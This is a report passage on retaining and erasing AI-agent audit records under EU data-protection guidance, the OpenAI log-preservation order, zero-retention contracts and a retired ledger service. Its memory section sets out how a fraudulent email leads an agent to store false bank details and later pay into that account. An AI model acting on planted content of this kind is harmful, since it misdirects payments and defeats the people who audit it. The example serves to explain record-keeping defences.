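The EDPB treats destroying keys as a useful measure but does not promise that it satisfies the law. According to its guidelines, the data becomes unintelligible only if the key had not already leaked, and only until someone breaks the encryption. The EDPB adds that even the best current encryption will become outdated if the data stays on a blockchain indefinitely. During the consultation, some respondents asked the EDPB to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) attributed these requests to a misinterpretation of the guidelines and did not adopt them.

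Under the EDPB's final guidelines, whether the proof on the blockchain can identify anyone by itself once the separately stored data is gone depends on the strength of the algorithm and the secrecy of the key or salt. An earlier summary for general readers (EDPB, 2025) was more reassuring, saying that it could not. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May considers that the final guidelines leave several key areas uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method of erasure satisfies EU law.

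The small records need a retention limit too. The EDPB notes that event logs and state transitions on a blockchain can be personal data if they identify someone directly or indirectly. A record that the agent refunded the deposit for flat 12 on 3 March identifies the tenant without naming them. Under the guidelines, a company may keep personal data for as long as the blockchain exists only if it can justify that period as necessary and proportionate to its purpose. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse.

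According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for consultation, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A list of keyed hashes would be personal data for the property company, which has the key. It would also be personal data for an auditor who processes it on the company's behalf, because the draft would apply the company's perspective. It might be anonymous for an independent researcher who has no realistic way to get the key or identify the tenants by other means. The draft also warns that identification tends to become easier over time and recommends rechecking the risk periodically.

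The company still does not have to erase the email whenever the tenant asks, because EU law lets an organisation keep personal data that it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. If the company still had the email, the November complaint would be a reason to keep it. The EDPB expects organisations to delete the data once those reasons and any statutory retention period have ended.

The ICO once took a more lenient view of data that is hard to delete. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the ICO would take no enforcement action over data that an organisation had put "beyond use". The organisation had to secure the data, share it with nobody, not intend to use it and commit to deleting it when that became feasible. An audit log could hardly meet these conditions while auditors still needed to use its data.

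### A court order to keep deleted chats

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In a copyright case brought by news publishers (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*), Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

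In January, Wang refused to order wholesale preservation and asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve and separate those chats without a court order.

At a hearing two weeks after the order, Wang said that it was not permanent and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that a district judge refused in June to reconsider the order.

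*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs on 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with a list of website domains. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

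The OpenAI case gives firms a reason to keep fewer records, since an opponent in court may obtain whatever they store. But a US firm that destroys records when it should expect a lawsuit can face penalties, and the October 2025 order that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs did not change this. A firm therefore needs a way to exempt selected records from deletion. Its software must check for an exemption before destroying a record's encryption key, because the record can't be read afterward.

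The European exception also required OpenAI to know where requests came from. A firm that removed location from all its records could not have separated the requests by origin.

### Zero-retention contracts and discontinued services

Under a *zero-retention* contract, a model provider does not store prompts and replies after it has answered, so a firm that loses its records cannot get them back from the provider. This leaves fewer copies of the tenant's email for an intruder to find, but the property company's own copy may be the only one. The company therefore has to save the prompt and the reply at the time of the call.

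Even under an ordinary contract, the provider's copies are a poor backup. Providers keep prompts for their own purposes, such as detecting abuse, and choose how long to keep them. A customer may have no right to get them back. The firm should also check which features a zero-retention contract covers, since a service that stores files or conversations for an agent to return to has to retain some data.

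Storage services can be discontinued too. Amazon's Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) was designed for records like these. It kept a permanent history of every change and let customers verify that nobody had altered it. Amazon ended support for QLDB on 31 July 2025, less than six years after its general release. Any customer required to keep records for six years would have had to move them before that period ended, even if it had stored them in QLDB's first week.

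A customer that moved to an ordinary database by copying only the current tables would keep the latest balances but lose the history behind them. To prove later that the old history was intact, it would need a full export with the original hashes, a program that can check them and, ideally, a hash that it gave to an outsider before the move. It should run the check before the old service closes, while it can still export anything that is missing.

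### Memories that outlast their sources

Persistent memory creates another way to lose evidence. Suppose the property company's agent reads the fraudulent email in March and saves "tenant's new account confirmed" to its memory. The company deletes the session history in June. In September the agent uses the memory to pay the same tenant a €90 refund for an electricity bill. The audit record correctly identifies the session that produced the memory, but that history is gone, so an investigator cannot see what "confirmed" meant.

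Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping the relevant parts of the session history for as long as the memory that came from them. A fixed 90-day limit cannot do this, so the deletion program has to look up which memories are still in use and keep the few messages each one came from. It can delete the rest of the session.

Merging memories increases the number of records a firm has to keep. If a memory combines entries from 12 sessions, the firm needs parts of all 12, and later merges add more. The firm could limit this growth by giving each memory an expiry date, after which the agent has to confirm the fact again from a current source. Reconfirming bank details would be a sensible precaution anyway.

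The same links matter when the tenant asks the company to erase her data. If the company deletes her email but not the memory made from it, the system may still use her account number. Without a record of which memories came from the email, the company would have to search for them by content, and could miss a summary that describes her without using her name.

### How often firms can produce the records

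No reliable survey or audit has measured how often firms can produce a complete record of an agent's action months later. The FCA found gaps in auditability at some firms but did not report how common they were. The recordings that lacked approvals and timestamps came from research tests, so they do not show what companies keep.

Asking managers whether they have an audit trail would not settle whether the records can be kept, because they may not know that part of it is failing. Part of OpenAI's audit trail was failing for three months, and the company learned of the fault from customers.

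A firm could test itself more directly by picking 60 agent actions at random from its bank statements and system logs of a year ago. For each action, it would ask staff to produce the approval, the exact request, the text the agent had read and the result. Staff should have to open and decrypt the files, because otherwise a valid link to an unreadable file would count as a success. If they succeed all 60 times, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than one action in 20 has an incomplete record. Even a few failures would show whether the firm is losing content, links or keys.
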